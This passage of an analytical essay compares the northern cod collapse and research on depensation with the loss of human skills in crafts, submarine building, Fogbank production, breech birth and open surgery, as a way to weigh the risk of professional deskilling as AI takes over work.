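With these catches, the average research tow would bring up 93 kg in 1981 and 49 kg in 1992. A skipper who could always find the densest patches would catch 1,000 kg per tow in both years. Those patches would hold about 30 per cent of the fish in 1992, up from 16 per cent in 1981, so the same amount of fishing would kill a larger share of the stock. After 1992, the dense patches disappeared too.

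*Spatial and temporal variation in the density of northern cod* explains the pattern by a small, constant number of dense groups, which fish from the sparser waters around them refill. It finds no southward movement of the stock. Rose, deYoung and colleagues (2000), in *Distribution shifts and overfishing the northern cod (Gadus morhua)*, conclude that the fish did move south in the early 1990s. On either account, boats could keep finding dense patches in a shrinking stock. Scientists had used commercial catch rates to help estimate the number of cod, so the rates hid both the decline and the growing share of the stock that boats were taking.

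Catch rates like these can cause a collapse by themselves. If boats catch as much per day from a small stock as from a large one, a fleet of constant size takes the same tonnage even as the stock shrinks. This has the same effect as the fixed quota in the fishery model, which wiped out a stock that had no depensation. Clark and Mangel modelled tuna fisheries and found that the way fish gather can cause sudden "catastrophes" and stop catch rates from tracking abundance.

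Catch rates for cod in the Gulf of Maine were later misleading in a similar way. Sand lance, another prey fish, drew the cod to one small bank. Between 2005 and 2010, the share of landings from a single square of 260 square kilometres rose from 12 to 45 per cent, and landings per unit of effort increased.

A hospital could make the same mistake. If it sends its hardest scans to the few radiologists who can still read them unaided, its error rate may stay steady even as the number of those radiologists falls. Testing a random sample of all its radiologists without AI would be the equivalent of a research trawl.

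### A recovery that took thirty years

The northern cod stock grew mainly between 2010 and 2016, then stalled until 2024. The government reopened the commercial fishery that year, allowing total removals of 21,317 tonnes in the first season and 42,867 tonnes in the next.

The fishery reopened more because scientists lowered the limit for a critical stock than because the stock had grown. Canada classes a stock as critical when it falls below a limit reference point. For northern cod, this limit used to be the average spawning stock of the 1980s, and the 2021 stock of about 400,000 tonnes was 52 per cent of it. In 2023 scientists set a new limit at 40 per cent of the spawning stock that would give the largest sustainable catch. A stock of roughly the same size was 116 per cent of the new limit.

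Regular and colleagues estimated at the time that the stock was more likely than not to decline by 2027, even without fishing. Instead, according to the 2026 assessment, it grew from about 338,000 tonnes in 2024 to 542,000 tonnes in 2026. The new assessment also lowered the estimate of natural deaths in 2023. The 2024 model had implied that 45 per cent of older cod died of natural causes that year, but the latest estimate implies 27 per cent.

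Fisheries and Oceans Canada now gives a 70 per cent probability that the northern cod stock is in the healthy zone, which starts at twice the limit. Oceana Canada's *Improved Northern Cod Outlook Doesn’t Mean Recovery* objects that the new status does not reflect a meaningful increase in cod, which is too strong given 60 per cent growth in two years. But the limit has moved again, from about 285,000 tonnes in the 2024 assessment to about 238,000 in the latest one. Today's stock would fall just short of the healthy zone under the earlier limit. The department acknowledges that its view of the stock has tended to improve more than the biomass alone would justify.

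The recovery is evidence that northern cod did not fall below any fixed threshold for renewal. A stock below such a threshold would have kept shrinking until it disappeared, but this one grew back from a small remnant while some fishing continued. The stock could still have fallen below a threshold that later moved, since the water has warmed and capelin have partly recovered.

Slow recovery doesn't prove depensation either. In Schaefer's model, which doesn't include depensation, a stock with a growth rate of 0.15 a year takes about 31 years to grow from 1 per cent of carrying capacity to half, even without fishing.

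Several neighbouring stocks have not recovered. Cod in the northern Gulf of St Lawrence have been in the critical zone since 1990 and are at 30 per cent of their limit (Fisheries and Oceans Canada, 2026). ECO Magazine's *Northern Cod Enters Healthy Zone for First Time Since 1992 Moratorium* reports that the government will not allow a directed commercial fishery for them through the end of the 2028–29 season. The stock off south-western Nova Scotia is down to 2,666 tonnes, or 24 per cent of its limit, according to Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *4X5Y Atlantic Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment in 2024* (2026).

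### Do scarce fish breed less well?

Statistical tests for depensation usually compare the number of recruits (young fish that survive to join the stock) with the total weight of the spawners that produced them. As spawners become scarcer, each one produces more recruits in most fishery models, but fewer under depensation.

The first large test, in 1995, found little sign of depensation. In *Population dynamics of exploited fish stocks at low population levels*, Myers, Barrowman and colleagues examined 128 stocks and detected it in only three. A later review, *The dynamics of fish populations at low abundance and prospects for rebuilding*, notes that chance alone would produce at least as many positive results. At the usual 5 per cent significance level, chance would produce about six.

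Yet many stocks were failing to recover. *Collapse and recovery of marine fishes* (Hutchings, 2000) found very little evidence of rapid recovery after prolonged declines, except possibly in herring and related species. *Marine Fish Population Collapses* (Hutchings and Reynolds, 2004) examined more than 230 populations, whose breeding stocks had fallen by a median of 83 per cent from their highest known levels. Most showed little or no change up to 15 years after a collapse, and reducing fishing was often not enough to bring about recovery. Hutchings and Reynolds list depensation as one possible reason, along with damaged habitat, changes in other species and the genetic effects of fishing.

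Keith and Hutchings (2012), in *Population dynamics of marine fishes at low abundance*, argue that the early tests had too few data from very small stocks to detect depensation reliably. They analysed 207 stocks of 104 species and grouped the data by the size of the spawning stock, as a percentage of its recorded maximum. Only 46 stocks had data in every group, including the lowest, below 10 per cent.

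Across all species, recruits per spawner rose as stocks shrank, as the standard models predict, but the size of the rise varied greatly between species. As spawning stocks fell from 60–80 per cent of their maximum to about 20 per cent, Atlantic herring rose from 3.9 to 13.7 recruits per kilogram of spawners, while Atlantic cod rose only from 0.53 to 1.0. Below 10 per cent, the cod figure fell back to about its level near the maximum. A stock near its maximum hardly grows, so a tiny stock with the same breeding rate might hardly grow either, unless fewer adults die. Most of this evidence comes from the western Atlantic, where the ecosystem was also changing.

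Combining stocks can also hide depensation. Herring look resilient as a species, but *Allee effects and the Allee-effect zone in northwest Atlantic cod* (Perälä, Hutchings and Kuparinen, 2022) cites a separate analysis that found depensation in four of nine herring stocks.

Perälä and colleagues studied cod on St Pierre Bank, south of Newfoundland, using records from 1959 to 2017. They fitted models with and without depensation, adding one year of data at a time. In 1959 and 1965, when spawners were plentiful, they could not tell from the data which model was better. By 1977 the stock had been small for long enough that the evidence for depensation was very strong. They estimated the threshold at about 45 per cent of the largest spawning stock on record, but the estimate fell by more than a quarter when they tightened the model's starting assumptions.

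This threshold is the size below which breeding is impaired, which is not the same as a renewal threshold. In the earlier example, growth per fish weakens once the stock falls below 60, but the stock can still recover unless it falls below the critical size of 20. Perälä and colleagues provide good evidence of depensation in this stock, but they do not locate a point of no return.

The stock was closed to fishing only from 1994 to 1996, after which Canadian catches quickly returned to the levels of the 1980s. Fisheries and Oceans Canada says the stock has been in the critical zone since 2000. Depensation may have slowed its recovery, but the renewed fishing may have done so too.

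Cod in the southern Gulf of St Lawrence are a closer example of a true renewal threshold. *Increased natural mortality at low abundance can generate an Allee effect* reports that deaths unrelated to fishing more than tripled in two decades and could drive the stock to extinction even if all fishing stopped. Predation is a possible reason. If predators keep eating nearly the same number of cod as the stock shrinks, they take a larger share each year, as boats do under a fixed quota.

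### Looking for thresholds in whole ecosystems

Ecologists have also looked for thresholds in whole communities of plants and animals. idw's *Are tipping points suitable concepts for developing environmental policies?* (2020) reports that Helmut Hillebrand of the University of Oldenburg and his colleagues combined 36 meta-analyses, covering 4,601 results from field experiments and observations. The results show how pressures such as warming, fertiliser, fishing and habitat loss affected processes such as plant growth and feeding.

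Stronger pressure changed the response in 23 of the 36 datasets. None of the datasets showed responses in two separate clusters, as they should have if many ecosystems had tipped into a different state. The responses should also have become more varied once some systems had crossed their thresholds, and only three datasets clearly fitted that pattern, including one on warming and corals.

Hillebrand's team then tested its methods on simulated data with built-in thresholds, and moderate random variation was enough to hide the thresholds. Hillebrand concludes that thresholds nobody can locate are a poor basis for policy, and warns that by waiting for clear tipping points, "we risk overlooking the small gradual changes". In his data, even weak pressures sometimes had large effects.

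Other ecologists replied that pooled data will hide thresholds that differ between ecosystems. Suppose 100 lakes each collapse suddenly, the first at a pressure of 1, the second at 2 and so on up to 100. The share of healthy lakes falls by one percentage point for each unit of pressure, so the pooled data show a steady decline even though every lake collapsed suddenly. The critics also point to studies of individual ecosystems that found abrupt shifts.

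The critics seem right that Hillebrand's result is of little use for predicting whether a particular lake will tip. They also argue that knowing a threshold exists can encourage caution even if its position is uncertain. But in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments, knowing there was a threshold was not enough when the range of possible positions was wide. Hillebrand's advice to act on gradual damage without waiting for proof of a threshold doesn't depend on which side is right.

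National statistics on skills could mislead in the same way as the pooled data. If 100 hospitals stop offering night surgery at different staffing levels, the national number offering it may fall smoothly, even though each town loses its service all at once.

### Professions that have never been small

The St Pierre Bank analysis suggests that records from a large, healthy profession cannot be used to predict how well it would renew itself if it became small. Useful evidence would have to come from places where it is already small, such as remote regions or rare specialities. Enough cases may be hard to find. *Critical patch size generated by Allee effect in gypsy moth, Lymantria dispar* similarly attributes the poor documentation of depensation in nature to the difficulty of finding individuals in sparse populations.

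A profession may fail to recover without having crossed a renewal threshold. Employers may still be cutting posts, as boats were still fishing St Pierre Bank. Or trainees may lack routine cases to practise on because AI handles them, much as cod lacked capelin. A third possibility is a shortage of teachers, the only one of the three that resembles depensation. A health service could test these explanations by giving trainees more unaided cases in some hospitals and bringing experienced teachers into others. If extra cases alone restored the skill, the shortage of teachers would not have been the main obstacle.

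Anyone judging such a recovery would need to measure it by the original standard. If an exam board lowers the pass mark or starts letting candidates use AI, the pass rate may rise while unaided skill stays the same. Giving a sample of candidates the original exam each year would show whether unaided skill had improved.

Good evidence that small professions can train newcomers as well as large ones would not rule out a collapse. A health ministry might cut the same number of posts every year because waiting times still look acceptable. Like a fixed fishing quota, those cuts could empty a speciality even without depensation.

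## Crafts and organisations that lost know-how

Records of lost skills are much less detailed than fishery records. They often show when people last used a skill, and sometimes what it took to recover it, but rarely how many practitioners remained in each year between. They are therefore better evidence of whether a loss was reversible than of whether it sped up once the number of practitioners fell below some threshold.

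### Britain's endangered crafts

The Red List of Endangered Crafts, which the charity Heritage Crafts has published since 2017, is the nearest thing to a survey of manual skills. It covers UK crafts that people have practised for at least two successive generations. *The Radcliffe Red List of Endangered Crafts*, the original report, calls a craft viable if it has enough craftspeople to pass the skill on to the next generation. A craft with few makers can therefore count as viable if they are training successors. A craft is "critically endangered" if there is a serious risk that nobody will practise it in the next generation, according to EXARC, a society for experimental archaeology.

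The table combines EXARC's count for 2017 with figures from the Heritage Crafts Association's *The HCA Red List of Endangered Crafts* (2019), the BBC's *Heritage Crafts*, and Heritage Crafts' *Craft skills remain under threat with 20 new additions* (2025).

| Edition | Crafts assessed | Critically endangered | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 169 | 17 | 10% |
| 2019 | 212 | 36 | 17% |
| 2023 | 259 | 62 | 24% |
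| 2025 | 285 | 72 | 25% |

The share of crafts classed as critically endangered more than doubled, but much of the early rise came from adding crafts that were already at risk. The 2019 list had 43 more crafts than the first list, and 36 new entries were immediately classed as endangered or critically endangered. Only six crafts moved into the critically endangered category from another category. One of these, sieve and riddle making, may have been recovering, since it was extinct in 2017 and had found makers again.

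Few crafts on the list have died out. The 2017 edition counted four extinctions within a generation, about 2 per cent of the crafts it covered. The total was still four in 2019, because one craft had returned and another had disappeared. Two new makers had taken up sieves and riddles and, according to the art education society NSEAD, were starting to produce them commercially. Ron MacDonald, the last maker of paper moulds and deckles (frames for making paper by hand), had died in 2017.

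Sieve making shows that a craft can restart after its trade has ended. It was probably an easy case, since people can copy old sieves, and the trade ended so recently that retired makers may still be alive. Reviving a craft after everyone who had seen the work had died would be harder.

The published totals count crafts, not makers, so they can't show whether a craft declines faster once it has few makers. Even if it doesn't, its risk of disappearing would rise steeply as the number of makers fell. Suppose nobody is training successors and each maker independently has a 50 per cent chance of stopping work within ten years. The chance of losing every maker in that decade is about 0.1 per cent for a craft with ten makers, 3 per cent with five, 25 per cent with two and 50 per cent with one. This rising risk is not depensation because, as with the mine in the fishery comparison, no departure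 hastens the others.

Heritage Crafts found no new extinctions between its 2023 and 2025 editions, although the 2023 edition listed 62 crafts as critically endangered. If each of those crafts had only one maker, with a 5 per cent chance of stopping in any year, about six should have disappeared in two years. If each had two such makers, the expected number would be about 0.6, and it would be more likely than not that none disappeared. The lack of extinctions is therefore weak evidence that makers are training successors. Comparing the number of trainees per maker in small and large crafts would be more informative. If small crafts had fewer trainees per maker, and demand didn't fully explain the difference, that would be a sign of depensation.

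### Practising on a schedule

Carpenters traditionally rebuild the main buildings of Japan's Ise shrine every 20 years to the same design, which keeps their skills alive. Someone who first takes part at 25 can do skilled work on the next rebuilding at 45 and advise on a third at 65. If the interval were 45 years, that carpenter would be 70 at the second rebuilding, and most of the others would have only documents and the old building to guide them.

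Twenty years is still a long gap between rebuildings. British engineers went almost as long between designing two classes of nuclear submarine, and they struggled badly when they started again. The Ise carpenters know when the next rebuilding is due and what they will have to build, and they can work on other timber buildings in the meantime. The submarine engineers didn't know when work would resume, had to produce a new design, and had few other places to practise.

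### A submarine yard after a long gap

RAND, an American research organisation, studied Britain's submarine programme for the Ministry of Defence in *Learning from Experience* (2011). The yard at Barrow, in north-west England, had built nearly all of the country's nuclear submarines. By March 1997, when the ministry signed a contract for the first three submarines of the new Astute class, employment at Barrow had fallen from more than 13,000 to about 3,000. Most of those who left were craftsmen, but many designers and engineers had also retired or changed careers.

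The yard had filled the gap by building surface ships, which kept some staff in work but didn't exercise the skills needed for a nuclear submarine. Many suppliers had left the industry when orders stopped, so the yard could no longer get most of the older equipment it had expected to reuse. The old drawings also had little detail, and Barrow's craftsmen had relied on years of experience to decide how to build from them.

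The ministry had meanwhile cut its own experts. About 50 of its staff had overseen the previous class at the yard, but only four were there when the Astute programme began. The ministry gave responsibility for the design to the main contractor, GEC Marconi, which had never designed a submarine. Officials assumed that experienced government engineers would move to the private sector to do the same work, but many had already retired or changed careers.

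Because so few people were checking, the extent of the trouble became clear only in August 2002, when the programme was more than three years late and several hundred million pounds over budget. The contractor was paid for installing pipe and cable, so the yard fitted them before the design was complete and later had to rip them out. Like the catch rates in the cod fishery, the amount of pipe installed was a poor measure of what the managers needed to know. An employer that gives work to AI and also cuts the people who can judge the results would be in a similar position to the ministry.

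Much of the rescue came from abroad. In 2003 about 100 designers and managers from General Dynamics Electric Boat, an American submarine builder, began helping, about a dozen of them at Barrow. They set up the design software, produced detailed drawings and passed on newer construction methods. An Electric Boat employee eventually became the project's director. In the fishery model, these people are the equivalent of fish arriving from outside. The United States had experienced designers to lend because it had gone ahead with a new submarine class while Britain delayed. If AI takes over the same work everywhere at about the same time, there may be no experienced people elsewhere to help.

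By 2009 the estimated cost was £1.35 billion, or 53 per cent, above the original contract price, and the first submarine was 57 months late. The gap also affected its testing, because the yard hadn't tested the first submarine of a new class for almost 17 years. But lost skill explains only part of the overrun. The yard changed owners three times in less than five years, the new design software raised costs instead of reducing them, and inflation was higher than expected. RAND's interviews also suggest that the original price was "too good to be true", so even a fully skilled yard would probably have exceeded it.

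RAND concludes that the ministry should have allowed for the difficulty of starting again, but not that Britain should have avoided the gap at any cost. Suppose the ministry could have kept 500 designers and engineers in practice for ten years at £60,000 a year each. That would have cost £300 million, and would have saved money overall if the gap caused more than about 22 per cent of the overrun, a share that RAND doesn't estimate. The staff would also have needed real submarine work, because waiting or designing supply ships would not have kept them in practice.

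A U.S. Naval Institute article (2012) similarly warns that skills in submarine design, construction and testing atrophy unless people take deliberate steps to preserve them. For periods without work, it suggests documenting past lessons, learning them and using them in later projects. An American attempt to restart production of a material for nuclear warheads shows how much documents can help once most of the people have gone.

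### Making Fogbank again

Fogbank is the code name of a secret material in some American nuclear warheads. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the warheads, began a programme to extend the life of the W76 submarine warhead and needed new Fogbank for it. GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report from the audit office of the US Congress, found that the NNSA had few records of how its predecessors made the material in the 1980s. Almost all the expert staff had retired or left, and a small pilot plant was the only original facility left.

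The agency recognised the danger early. It planned to open a new plant in March 2005, leaving two years to relearn the process before full production. Until then, staff would practise in the pilot plant and consider a substitute material. But the new plant opened about a year late, and work in the pilot plant stopped for a time after 2003 because the agency moved the money to other programmes. The agency also dropped the substitute, confident that it could make Fogbank because its predecessors had done so. It had warned in a review of an earlier programme that such assumptions were often wrong.

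In March 2007 the agency discovered problems with the final batches. An emergency effort called Code Blue failed to fix them in time, and completion of the first refurbished warhead slipped from September 2007 to September 2008. Of the $69 million in extra costs, $22 million went on solving the production problems and $23 million on developing the substitute. The largest share, $24 million, kept the warhead assembly plant on standby for a year, which included maintaining its technicians' skills.

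The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes*, drawing on a 2009 article from Los Alamos National Laboratory, describes how staff reconstructed the process for making Fogbank from historical records. Their Fogbank was purer than the original, but existing warheads needed an impurity that it lacked, so staff changed the process to put it back. The original makers may not have known that the impurity mattered either, since the old process supplied it without anyone planning for it. If so, interviewing them before they retired would not have been enough. The agency would have needed to keep making the material, or to test new batches much earlier.

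NNSA denies that it forgot how to make Fogbank. In answers reprinted in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), it attributes the trouble to the normal difficulties of starting to produce a complex material, which the retirements made worse. It calls the new product "as good as, if not better than, the original". Its dispute with GAO is partly about what counts as lost knowledge, since having a recipe is different from being able to use it. By March 2007, the agency could not produce usable Fogbank.

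The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation argued that poor planning mattered at least as much as the lack of trained staff. GAO's findings support this, since the new plant was delayed almost exactly as long as the warhead. But the agency was also out of practice at planning such projects. This was the site's first new manufacturing plant in 30 years, and GAO says a lack of recent experience in managing construction and applying safety guidelines increased the risk of problems.

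Weapons scientists had worried about such losses long before. The Los Angeles Times (1995) reported that they were compiling an archive because know-how passed "from scientist to scientist" was atrophying. Los Alamos scientists warned that without the archive, the country might be unable to maintain its warheads in 10 or 20 years. The Fogbank failure came 12 years later and caused a delay of about a year, which was much milder than they had feared. The milder outcome doesn't show how much the archive helped.

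Some records are far richer than those for Fogbank. *Raiders of the Lost Archive* (Coggeshall, 2020) describes hundreds of boxes from Rocky Flats, the Colorado plant that made most of the plutonium cores in the American stockpile. They contain laboratory notebooks, welding procedures and technical illustrations from production between 1952 and 1989. An archive like this could save a new team many failed attempts, but the team would still need to practise welding and make trial batches, because the old staff may have left out details they never had reason to notice.

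### When nobody needs the old skill

People often give up a craft because they have found something cheaper or better. Julius's *Heritage craft is under serious threat* lists hand-stitched cricket balls and lacrosse sticks among the crafts now extinct in the UK, yet British players still have balls and sticks. In an article carried by Magzter, Daniel Carpenter, who runs Heritage Crafts, grants that some crafts have always died out while others grew to replace them, but he considers the current losses different, "like an extinction-level event". The Red List shows many crafts at risk, but few have disappeared so far.

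Losing a craft usually does little harm when customers can judge the replacement for themselves. A lacrosse player can tell that a stick is bad without knowing how to make one, but a patient generally can't tell whether an AI system has misread a scan. If only practitioners can find the new method's errors, losing those practitioners makes it harder to know whether the new method is better than the old one.

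The substitute for Fogbank had the same difficulty. It was cheaper and easier to produce and might have made the old skill unnecessary, but in 2000 computer models couldn't show conclusively that it would work in exactly the same way. The Navy preferred the original because it had a record in nuclear tests. The agency maintained its warheads without such tests, so it couldn't test the substitute that way. By 2007 the models had improved, and the agency expected to certify the substitute by the end of 2009. Keeping the old skill would have been most useful in the years before anyone could show that the substitute worked.

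An organisation may also wrongly conclude that it no longer needs a skill. The US government decided to end Fogbank production in the early 1990s, before anyone had planned the W76 programme. Old stock can hide such a mistake for a while. When NNSA refurbished the B61 bomb, it no longer made one of the materials and failed to produce a substitute. It met its deadline partly by reusing the original material from decommissioned bombs and partly because the government had cut the number of bombs to refurbish by about two-thirds.

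### How typical are famous losses?

Skills that survive with few practitioners seldom make the news, so a collection of famous losses exaggerates how often small groups lose a skill. Fogbank also attracted attention because it was useful in arguments about weapons policy. Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Curating the Stockpile* criticises advocates of new warheads for citing the loss of know-how as a reason to build them, and says the agency only needed to give Fogbank production more emphasis. The group favours disarmament, so it also has an interest in how people interpret the case.

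Looking at every case in a defined group can reduce this bias. GAO's report covers the first three weapons in the American refurbishment programme, and production went badly for all of them. The W87 warhead ran more than $300 million over budget and about two years late, partly because the agency was restarting an "atrophied production complex" and had to train technicians. The B61 lacked a material and the W76 lacked usable Fogbank. This makes Fogbank look less exceptional, but it doesn't show how often dormant skills fail in general. GAO concentrated on the most serious technical problems, and it found management failures in all three programmes.

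The Red List gives more support to the objection, because it includes crafts that survive with few makers. Some of them may last for decades, though others may have died out before anyone compiled a list. For a fair test, researchers could list every rarely used skill in, for example, a large engineering company and record how many people could perform each one. Ten years later, they would ask the remaining staff to demonstrate each skill. This would count the skills that survived unnoticed as well as those whose loss caused an expensive failure.

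### What kind of decline was it?

None of these cases demonstrates a renewal threshold, because none shows that a shortage of practitioners stopped a skill from being passed on. The UK lost paper-mould making when its last maker died, so the provision threshold was one person. The Fogbank experts retired or left after production ended, and there is no sign that each departure made the next one more likely.

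Barrow comes closer to a self-reinforcing loop. Fewer orders drove away suppliers and designers, which made the next submarine more expensive, and higher costs can lead to fewer orders. The government cut its planned number of attack submarines from ten in 1998 to eight in 2003, but it might have done so anyway, because the Cold War had ended and defence budgets were tight. By 2011 the yard had delivered the first Astute and was working on several more, so if there was such a loop, it had not led to collapse.

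Skill at Barrow could have declined gradually as submarine work dwindled. But RAND gives only a high and a low figure for employment, which fit either a steady decline or a sudden collapse. It is also unclear whether the yard showed hysteresis. New orders in 1997 did not quickly restore its competence, but designers take years to train, and Electric Boat stepped in before anyone could see whether the yard would recover without help.

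Sieve making, Fogbank and submarine design are better examples of know-how that was recovered with extra people, time or money. Sieve making needed two people willing to take it up. Making Fogbank again took about eight years from the decision to do so, and the Astute submarine programme needed a larger budget and foreign experts. The Navy could wait for Fogbank because it kept its old warheads in service and replaced their ageing parts. A hospital whose staff had forgotten how to read scans without AI would have no equivalent of those warheads to rely on while they relearned the skill.

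## Trained professions that lost a skill

Anyone can take up sieve making, but a surgeon or an airline pilot needs a licence, an approved place to train and enough recent practice to stay qualified. Courts, insurers and professional bodies also influence which methods they use. These rules often take effect at a fixed number of cases or on a fixed date, so they can turn a gradual fall in practice into a sudden local loss of skill.

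### When every hospital has too few cases

Suppose 100 hospitals each treat 30 cases of a condition a year. A practitioner needs 10 cases a year to stay competent, so each hospital can keep three practitioners competent. A new treatment gradually replaces the old one. The table compares leaving the cases that still get the old treatment at all 100 hospitals with sending them to ten centres.

| Cases per hospital | Total cases | Practitioners, cases spread over 100 hospitals | Practitioners, cases gathered in ten centres |
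|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 3,000 | 300 | 300 |
| 20 | 2,000 | 200 | 200 |
| 15 | 1,500 | 100 | 150 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 100 | 100 |
| 9 | 900 | 0 | 90 |
| 5 | 500 | 0 | 50 |

If a practitioner needs at least 10 cases a year to keep a skill, a fall from 10 cases per hospital to 9 reduces the total work by only a tenth, but all 100 hospitals lose the skill. If the remaining 900 cases were divided among ten centres instead, each would have 90 a year, enough for nine practitioners. Real hospitals vary in size, so they would fall below that minimum at different times.

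As cases become rarer, a hospital loses the ability to train new practitioners before it loses the ability to treat patients. Suppose a trainee has to perform 20 cases to qualify, a case counts only for the person who performs it, and the current practitioner needs 10 cases a year to stay competent. A hospital with 15 cases a year can give five to a trainee, who then qualifies in four years. With 11 cases a year, qualifying takes 20 years. With 10, the hospital still has a competent practitioner but can't train a successor, and patients won't notice until that practitioner leaves.

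Surgeons repair aortic aneurysms, which are bulges in the body's main artery, either through a large cut (open surgery) or from inside the blood vessel (endovascular surgery). *Simulation-Based Training in Aortic Aneurysm Surgery* gives a minimum of 30 repairs a year for each centre, including at least 15 of each type. A hospital that goes from 15 open repairs a year to 14 no longer meets this standard, though its skill has hardly declined.

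The evidence behind such minimums is less clear-cut. *Beyond Volume Metrics* cites a German national study that found fewer deaths in hospitals performing more than 30 repairs a year, and put the best volume at about 75 planned operations. The paper challenges the case for large centres, using results from one small-to-medium hospital. One hospital can't settle the matter, but a minimum based on averages will probably close some good units. Large centres are also less help in an emergency, because a patient with a burst aneurysm may not survive a long journey.

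Training programmes can face a similar limit. *Case Log Trends of Graduating Obstetrics and Gynecology Residents* explains that the body that accredits American residencies, the posts in which new doctors train as specialists, uses trainees' case records in its decisions. If an accreditor keeps its minimum number of cases while cases fall, a hospital may lose its trainees even though its surgeons are still good. If the accreditor lowers the minimum, trainees qualify with less experience.

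### Breech birth after the Term Breech Trial

At the end of pregnancy, about 3 to 4 per cent of babies are in the breech position, with their bottom or feet down instead of their head. Delivering them vaginally takes particular skill, because the head comes out last and a delay can starve the baby of oxygen. Most obstetricians now deliver them by caesarean instead.

The Term Breech Trial, published in 2000, randomly assigned 2,088 women in 26 countries to a planned caesarean or a planned vaginal birth. O&G Magazine's *Breech* (2010) reports that 1.6 per cent of babies in the caesarean group died or suffered serious harm, compared with 5.0 per cent in the vaginal birth group. The trial found no clear difference in serious harm to the mothers.

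In the Netherlands, the caesarean rate for breech babies rose from 50 to 80 per cent within two months. Elsewhere the change had begun much earlier. In Australia, the share of term breech babies born vaginally fell from 23.1 per cent in 1991 to 3.7 per cent in 2005, with only a small immediate drop after the trial. American doctors had largely stopped delivering breech babies vaginally by 1985. *The term breech* puts their caesarean rate for these babies at 10.7 per cent in 1956, and by 1985 it was 85 per cent.

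*Recent trends in breech delivery in the Netherlands* (Molkenboer, Bouckaert and Roumen, 2003) concludes that the trial amplified an existing trend, and that Dutch obstetricians acted so quickly for legal, psychological and emotional reasons as well as scientific ones. After those two months, the obstetricians had stopped practising breech delivery but still knew how to do it. The skill would be lost only as their memories faded and new doctors replaced them.

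Dutch babies benefited from the change. In a study of 58,320 women, described by Contemporary OB/GYN, deaths fell from 1.3 to 0.7 per 1,000 after the trial. Deaths after planned vaginal births stayed almost the same, at 1.7 per 1,000 before and 1.6 afterwards. So these figures show no sign that the remaining vaginal births became more dangerous as doctors got less practice, although doctors may have chosen their patients more carefully.

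In a 2006 survey reported by O&G Magazine, only half of Australia's final-year obstetric trainees felt confident delivering breech babies vaginally, and 11 per cent of senior trainees planned to offer such births as specialists. One specialist wrote in the article that they had learned the skill from senior colleagues but had no chance to teach it in their five years as a specialist.

A shortage of skilled staff can further reduce how often a skill is practised. Britain's Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists lists the absence of a trained clinician among the factors that make vaginal breech birth riskier. This is sensible advice for each woman, but as fewer clinicians have the skill, more women will have caesareans, leaving trainees fewer vaginal breech births to learn from.

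Fear of legal claims also discourages vaginal breech births. Walker, Das and colleagues (2023), in *How safe is it to plan a vaginal breech birth*, report that poorly managed vaginal breech births account for 12 per cent of obstetric claims for cerebral palsy in Britain's National Health Service (NHS), although only 0.3 per cent of all births are of this kind. Breech babies face higher risks however they are born, so lack of skill explains only part of the gap. A hospital can reduce its risk of claims by training staff or by avoiding these births, and avoiding them is easier in the short run.

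This is the best candidate so far for a renewal threshold in a real profession, because a shortage of practitioners directly reduces the supply of new ones. Nobody has shown where the threshold lies or that any country has crossed it.

### Changing the guidelines was not enough

*Revisiting the management of term breech presentation* says that many of the women in the Term Breech Trial did not meet strict criteria for a vaginal birth and that some had poorly managed labours, as the trial's own researchers acknowledged. A follow-up of some of the children after two years found no difference in death or delayed development between the groups, according to *Breech birth at home*. A 2015 review of the randomised trials still favoured caesareans for babies' short-term health, but most of its cases came from this trial.

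The American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists recommended planned caesareans for breech babies in 2001. In 2006 it accepted that a planned vaginal birth could be reasonable under a hospital's own protocol. *Impact of implementation of a breech clinic in a tertiary hospital* notes that British, French and Canadian professional bodies now support the option too. Yet *Learning Breech Birth in an Upright Position Is Influenced by Preexisting Experience* reports that more than 80 per cent of breech pregnancies at term end in a caesarean.

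That looks like hysteresis, but the original causes remain. The short-term evidence still favours caesareans, doctors still fear being sued and many women may prefer a planned operation. A better test would compare hospitals that have the same guidelines and similar patients but differ in whether they have experienced teachers.

OptiBreech, a British programme, is trying to rebuild the skill. A specialist midwife coordinates a small experienced team that attends breech births and trains other staff. *The feasibility of team care for women* describes a first study at 13 NHS sites, in which 82 women planned vaginal births. Sites with a specialist midwife recruited 0.90 women a month, compared with 0.40 at the others.

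Even at the better rate, only about 11 women a year would plan a vaginal breech birth at a hospital. In the later group that Walker and colleagues studied, 45 per cent of the women with such plans gave birth vaginally. At that rate, about five of the 11 would do so, and some of their babies would have turned head-down before birth. On an ordinary rota, five different people might attend those five births, so nobody would get regular practice.

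The early safety results are encouraging. Of the 97 babies whose mothers had planned a vaginal breech birth, 4.1 per cent went to a neonatal unit, compared with 3.9 per cent of the 77 others. But rare harm can't be ruled out yet, because Walker and colleagues say that detecting differences in rare outcomes will take thousands of births.

Obstetricians still need some of the skill even if nearly every woman chooses a caesarean. A baby may arrive too quickly for an operation, or staff may discover the breech position only during labour. *Learning Breech Birth in an Upright Position Is Influenced by Preexisting Experience* argues that not every department has to offer planned breech births, but that every obstetrician should be able to handle an unexpected one.

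### Open surgery after keyhole methods

In keyhole surgery, surgeons operate through small cuts using a camera. Patients usually recover faster than after open surgery, but heavy bleeding may force the surgeon to switch to an open operation, possibly one they have rarely performed.

A falling share of open operations can exaggerate how much practice surgeons have lost. *The Trend of Cholecystectomies After the Introduction of Laparoscopic Surgery* reports that at a district hospital in Abuja, Nigeria, every gallbladder removal was open until 2015, but only 1 of 19 was in 2019. The hospital was also doing far more of these operations, so the number of open ones fell only from an average of 2.6 a year to 2. *Impact of a Simulated Laparoscopic Training Program* reports that trainees who finished a three-year general surgery programme elsewhere between 2012 and 2015 had performed an average of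 117 keyhole and 25 open gallbladder removals, which still gave them considerable open experience.

Open surgery on blood vessels declined much more steeply. *Vascular Anastomoses and Dissection* cites a finding that every major type of open vascular surgery fell by 54 to 83 per cent from 1999 to 2012. If a trainee's share of cases stayed the same, 20 operations of one type in 1999 would have become between three and nine in 2012. American accreditors still expect general surgery trainees to master some of these techniques.

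The remaining open cases also tend to be harder, because surgeons use the newer methods where the anatomy is straightforward. Trainees therefore lose the simple cases that would have prepared them for difficult ones. Aziz (2015), in *Vascular Surgery Trainees Still Need to Learn How to Sew*, warns that poor training combined with more complex operations may lead to worse results.

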